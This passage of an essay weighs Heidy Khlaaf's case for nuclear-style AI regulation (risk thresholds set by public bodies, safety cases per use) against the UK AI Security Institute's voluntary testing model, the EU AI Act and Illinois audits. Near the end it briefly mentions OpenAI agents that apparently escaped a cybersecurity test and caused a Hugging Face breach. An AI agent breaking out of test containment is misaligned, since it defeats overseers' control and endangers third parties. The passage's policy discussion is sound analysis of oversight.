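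It's hard to tell from outside whether a government test has ever delayed or changed a release. According to TIME, AISI often doesn't disclose its results or whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Davies's account suggests that companies do change their safeguards, but there is less evidence about delays. AISI tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch and found no significant, previously unknown risks, two people told TIME, so the test gave Google little reason to wait. Anthropic announced restrictions on access to Mythos Preview before AISI published anything, though AISI could have shared findings privately. The experts who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute said that evaluations might not always lead to meaningful changes in company practice or release decisions.

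### Independence and voluntary access

AISI describes itself as an independent evaluator, and it is financially independent. It has an annual budget of about £66 million and no commercial conflict of interest, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 column defending the institute. Many of its technical staff took a pay cut to join.

AISI is much less independent in what it gets to test. In 2023 the government asked AI companies for their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request. TIME reports that officials thought it far more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to risk losing access. Officials did get the companies to promise not to log AISI's tests, which ran on the companies' computers. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute noted reports that three of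 the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it requested to their latest models before release. Access had improved by January 2025, but it still depended on the companies' consent.

"We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Khlaaf has demanded evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. She seems to object to the role AISI wants, which is to be a "constructive partner" to developers while also checking their claims, although she hasn't commented on that phrase.

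AISI's defenders can point out that it publishes results that are unflattering to the companies. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Indian Express, and its incident report named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved. That is evidence against the idea that AISI goes easy on its partners. But Anthropic publicly thanked AISI for its leadership on the incident, so the report shows little about what happens when a company objects. A better test would be a case in which AISI published a finding against a company's wishes and still got access to that company's next model.

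## The regulation Khlaaf proposes

Khlaaf wants governments to regulate AI roughly as they regulate nuclear reactors and aircraft. Public bodies would decide how much risk people should bear from a particular use of AI, and a developer would have to show that its system stayed below that level before anyone relied on it.

Khlaaf has never written her proposed regulation as a draft law, so this outline comes mostly from her 2023 TIME article and her 2025 paper with Myers West. The paper is about military AI, so applying it to civilian systems takes some inference, though Khlaaf and Myers West say that military and civilian safety standards can set precedents for each other.

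Khlaaf's comments to WIRED in November 2026 suggest that she thinks this matters most in nuclear power. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian report on the WIRED article, she warned that using AI models to operate nuclear systems would be extremely unsafe and could cause catastrophic failures. Nuclear power already has regulators and agreed limits on risk, so her approach there would mainly require regulators to hold AI to their existing rules.

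### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West take their division of labour from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. For Starr, how likely a reactor is to fail and how many people a failure would kill are questions for scientists, but whether the public should accept that risk in return for electricity is a political question. He thought that technologists in a democracy only provide the estimates, and he saw it as a sign of autocracy when they also made the decision.

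The decision is political partly because there is more than one way to add up harm, and engineers can't determine by measurement how to weigh risks to individuals against risks to society. Suppose one accident disables a single person for a year, and another disables 365 people for a day each. Both add up to 365 lost days, but under what Starr called an individual value system, each further day that a person loses counts for more than the last, so the first accident is worse. He thought that autocracies and armed forces gave too much weight to risks to society as a whole, while democracies also counted risks to individuals.

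Starr also proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 per million people, which he compared to the risks people accept in daily life. His design target was 10⁻⁸, or 0.01 per million. (Khlaaf and Myers West's footnote gives 0.1, which is ten times too high.) In a country of 70 million people, the limit would allow 7,000 deaths a year and the target about two deaths every three years. The public might reasonably want a say in where a technology falls between the two.

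But Starr was himself an engineer recommending thresholds, which fits his own rule only if elected bodies are free to reject the recommendation. Khlaaf and Myers West seem to accept this, since they describe American safety thresholds as the work of elected representatives and regulators, with experts helping to build consensus. Their demand is probably most defensible if it means that AI companies may advise on the threshold but shouldn't choose it. They don't say which body should set thresholds for AI, or how it would arrive at a number.

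### From a threshold to an approval

Once there is a threshold, the developer has to describe the intended use and look for hazards. Khlaaf and Myers West mention several established methods for finding hazards. In a fault tree analysis, engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they go through each component and work out what would happen if it failed.

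In the safety case, the developer then uses the results to argue that the system meets the threshold. The case can include "defeaters", which are claims that would undermine the argument if true, so that the developer has to look for evidence against its own conclusion. Khlaaf and Myers West note that regulators often use safety cases as a basis for approvals.

In its safety framework, Google DeepMind describes setting a robustness target based on a safety case. Khlaaf thinks this gets the order wrong, because a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing threshold.

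In the TIME article, Khlaaf wrote that nuclear-level methods already existed for AI's hardware, software and data, and that AI companies could adopt them for high-risk uses at any time. She didn't list the methods, but she may have meant audits against standards such as IEC 61508, for safety-related electronic systems, and DO-178C, for aircraft software, which her AI Now biography mentions.

The article also describes nuclear operators' legal duty to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In Britain, this means an operator must take a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An operator that already meets the threshold must therefore still make cheap safety improvements. Khlaaf doesn't explicitly propose this duty for AI, but the 2025 paper includes the same principle in its definition of safety, so she would presumably want it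 to apply.

### One model in two uses

In a hypothetical example, not Khlaaf's, a company sells the same language model to an advertising agency, which uses it to draft adverts, and to an ambulance service, which uses it to sort emergency calls by urgency.

The agency needs no safety case. The worst likely outcome is a false or offensive advert, and ordinary consumer law can deal with that.

The ambulance service gets a million calls a year, 20,000 of them for people who need help immediately. After a public consultation, the regulator decides that the new system may send at most 1 in 10,000 of these calls, or two a year, to the slow queue. The developer then studies what could go wrong. A caller might whisper because there is an intruder in the house, or the transcription might drop the "not" from "not breathing".

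In tests on recorded calls, the model ranks 0.5% of the urgent ones as minor. That would be 100 calls a year, so the model alone does not meet the threshold. The developer adds a dispatcher who listens to every call that the model ranks as minor and catches 98% of its mistakes. The expected number of missed calls falls to two a year, and the system just meets the threshold.

The regulator should still ask whether the two percentages can simply be multiplied. A dispatcher is likely to mishear the same whispering caller the model misheard, and dispatchers may pay less attention after months in which the model is nearly always right. If the regulator is satisfied, it approves this version of the model for this service, with the dispatcher in place. Another service that wanted to save money by omitting the dispatcher would need a new safety case.

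### Why she rejects licences for capable models

Sam Altman called instead for a US federal agency that would license the creation of models above a certain level of capability. Khlaaf rejected this in the TIME article, although she does not object to licensing nuclear operators. A nuclear licence covers what an operator does at a facility, whereas Altman's would apply to a model before anyone had decided how to use it.

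Khlaaf argued that AI systems contain no unique software components that would justify a licensing scheme. They run on ordinary hardware and software, and even generative AI relies on deep neural networks, a technique she dates to the 1970s. She concluded that a licensing law would have to define AI so broadly that it interfered with software in general, and that it would reserve basic building blocks of technology for "a privileged few".

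The first part of this argument looks weak, because a spreadsheet would fall far below a high capability threshold even if it shares components with a chatbot. The worry about privilege is more serious, because companies that already have powerful models could afford a licence more easily than newcomers.

Khlaaf's nuclear analogy can also support licensing. She points out that regulators control each part of a nuclear system separately, from the uranium to the concrete, even though no part could cause a nuclear catastrophe alone. But concrete needs special scrutiny only when it goes into something like a reactor, while governments control uranium wherever it is, partly because someone might steal it. Khlaaf treats a model like the concrete, but people who worry mainly about misuse will think a very capable model is more like the uranium, and the fact that its components are ordinary doesn't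 show which comparison is right.

She also distrusted Altman's motive for proposing licences. He had said that the EU's AI Act would "over-regulate" and that OpenAI's existing systems weren't high-risk, while asking for strict licensing of more powerful models. Khlaaf thought this drew attention away from present systems, where small faults can have large effects. Her example was the 2003 blackout across the north-eastern United States and Canada, which she traced to a race condition, a software bug in which the result depends on the timing of events. This is a good argument against having licences instead of rules for current uses, but it doesn't show that a government couldn't have both.

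The ambulance service could buy a small, old model that falls far below any capability threshold but might miss more urgent calls than a powerful one. A capability licence would do nothing to prevent this. This may be the strongest argument for Khlaaf's approach, though she doesn't make it in the article.

### Whether established standards fit neural networks

Most existing standards are meant for software that people write line by line. Under DO-178C, for example, developers trace code back to requirements and show how thoroughly their tests exercise it. Developers don't write a language model's billions of weights to meet individual requirements, so they have nothing quite comparable to trace.

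Khlaaf's 2023 claim that the methods were ready to adopt does not account for this problem. In their more careful 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West accept that engineers have to adapt their methods to the new hazards of a technology. They also say that AI poses an intractable number of risks compared with earlier systems, partly because the same input may not always produce the same output.

If the risks are intractable, it may be impossible to write a convincing safety case for a language model alone. Khlaaf seems willing to accept that result. In Weihe's interview, *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*, she said that AI algorithms are unsuitable where precision and safety are critical, because they rely on statistical inference and so have persistent accuracy problems. On this view, if a neural network can't meet the standard, the regulator should reject it rather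 than lower the standard.

That is convincing for a reactor's shutdown system, since simpler software can do the job. It's less convincing for an ambulance service with so few dispatchers that callers wait ten minutes for an answer, because refusing an imperfect system could also lead to deaths. Khlaaf and Myers West say that thresholds should come from a trade-off between risk and benefit that society accepts, so when setting a threshold, the regulator could choose to count the callers the system would save.

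Engineers can also build a safe system around an unreliable part. Khlaaf and Myers West allow for risk reduction through the wider system or the way people operate it, and in the ambulance example much of that reduction comes from the dispatcher. This makes the objection less serious, but the service won't save much time if the dispatcher has to check every minor call.

Khlaaf blamed the Hugging Face breach on poor engineering around OpenAI's agents. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she adds that talk of the models' autonomy lets the company avoid responsibility. A safety case would have made that harder, because OpenAI would have had to explain beforehand how it would contain the agents, and a regulator could have held it to that explanation.

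### The cost of waiting for approval

Khlaaf told Weihe that nuclear plants have taken 10 to 20 years on average to build. Construction takes up much of that time, so the figure doesn't measure the delay regulation causes. Still, AI companies often replace their models within months, so a year-long review could outlast the model it covers. If every update required a new approval, the ambulance service might have to keep using a worse version while it waited.

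Khlaaf answers that the slow work helps make a system safe. When Weihe asked about Microsoft's plan to use language models to speed up nuclear approvals, she said that producing the documents was "a safety process in itself" and that people who saw it as burdensome paperwork misunderstood nuclear safety. An engineer who has to write down every way a pump could fail may well discover one that nobody had considered.

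In *Fission for Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, 2025), she and Sofia Guerra extend this criticism to governments. They object to efforts to loosen nuclear oversight so that operators can build plants for AI data centres faster. The principles under pressure include the rule that radiation exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable and the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even a tiny dose adds some risk. They complain that nobody has well-tested alternatives to these principles, and warn that regulators are losing their independence.

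None of this answers the complaint that delay can do harm even when the paperwork is useful. Khlaaf could reply better by citing the duty to do what is reasonably practicable, which already takes cost into account. She could add that most uses of AI, like the adverts, would need no approval. Where approval was needed, the expense would still favour large companies, which is close to her own complaint about licensing.

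### How European and Illinois law compare

The EU has had legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026, while the British and American institutes depend on developers' consent. But the AI Act's strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category based on the model rather than a stated use. Khlaaf told Weihe that the definition was inconsistent and far too broad, because it combines the safety of a system with wider societal, financial and economic risks. The two kinds of risk call for different remedies. An engineer can add a safeguard to a system that sorts emergency calls, but a safeguard of that kind won't help much with a financial crisis.

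The Act's rules for high-risk uses are much closer to what she wants. They start from a system's purpose, and the version the EU adopted in 2024 lists sorting emergency calls as a high-risk use. Developers have to identify and reduce the risks. But for most of the listed uses, developers check their own compliance, and no regulator has to approve a safety case first. The Act also sets no numerical threshold, which leaves developers considerable freedom to decide which remaining risks are acceptable. In 2023 Khlaaf called the Act "whittled down" compared with nuclear regulation, and that still seems right.

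These rules have yet to take effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The EU can examine a general-purpose model at least 16 months before the high-risk duties apply to anyone who builds an emergency-call system with it. Khlaaf has no known comment on the delay, but her argument implies that the EU should have put the high-risk duties first.

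Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. Khlaaf is not known to have commented on this either. The audits would provide some of the independent scrutiny she has called for, although an auditor chosen and paid by the developer might not count as insulated from industry. The requirement also applies to large developers rather than to dangerous uses, so a small firm could sell an emergency-call system without an audit. If the auditors only check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, the company will still decide how much risk the public must bear.
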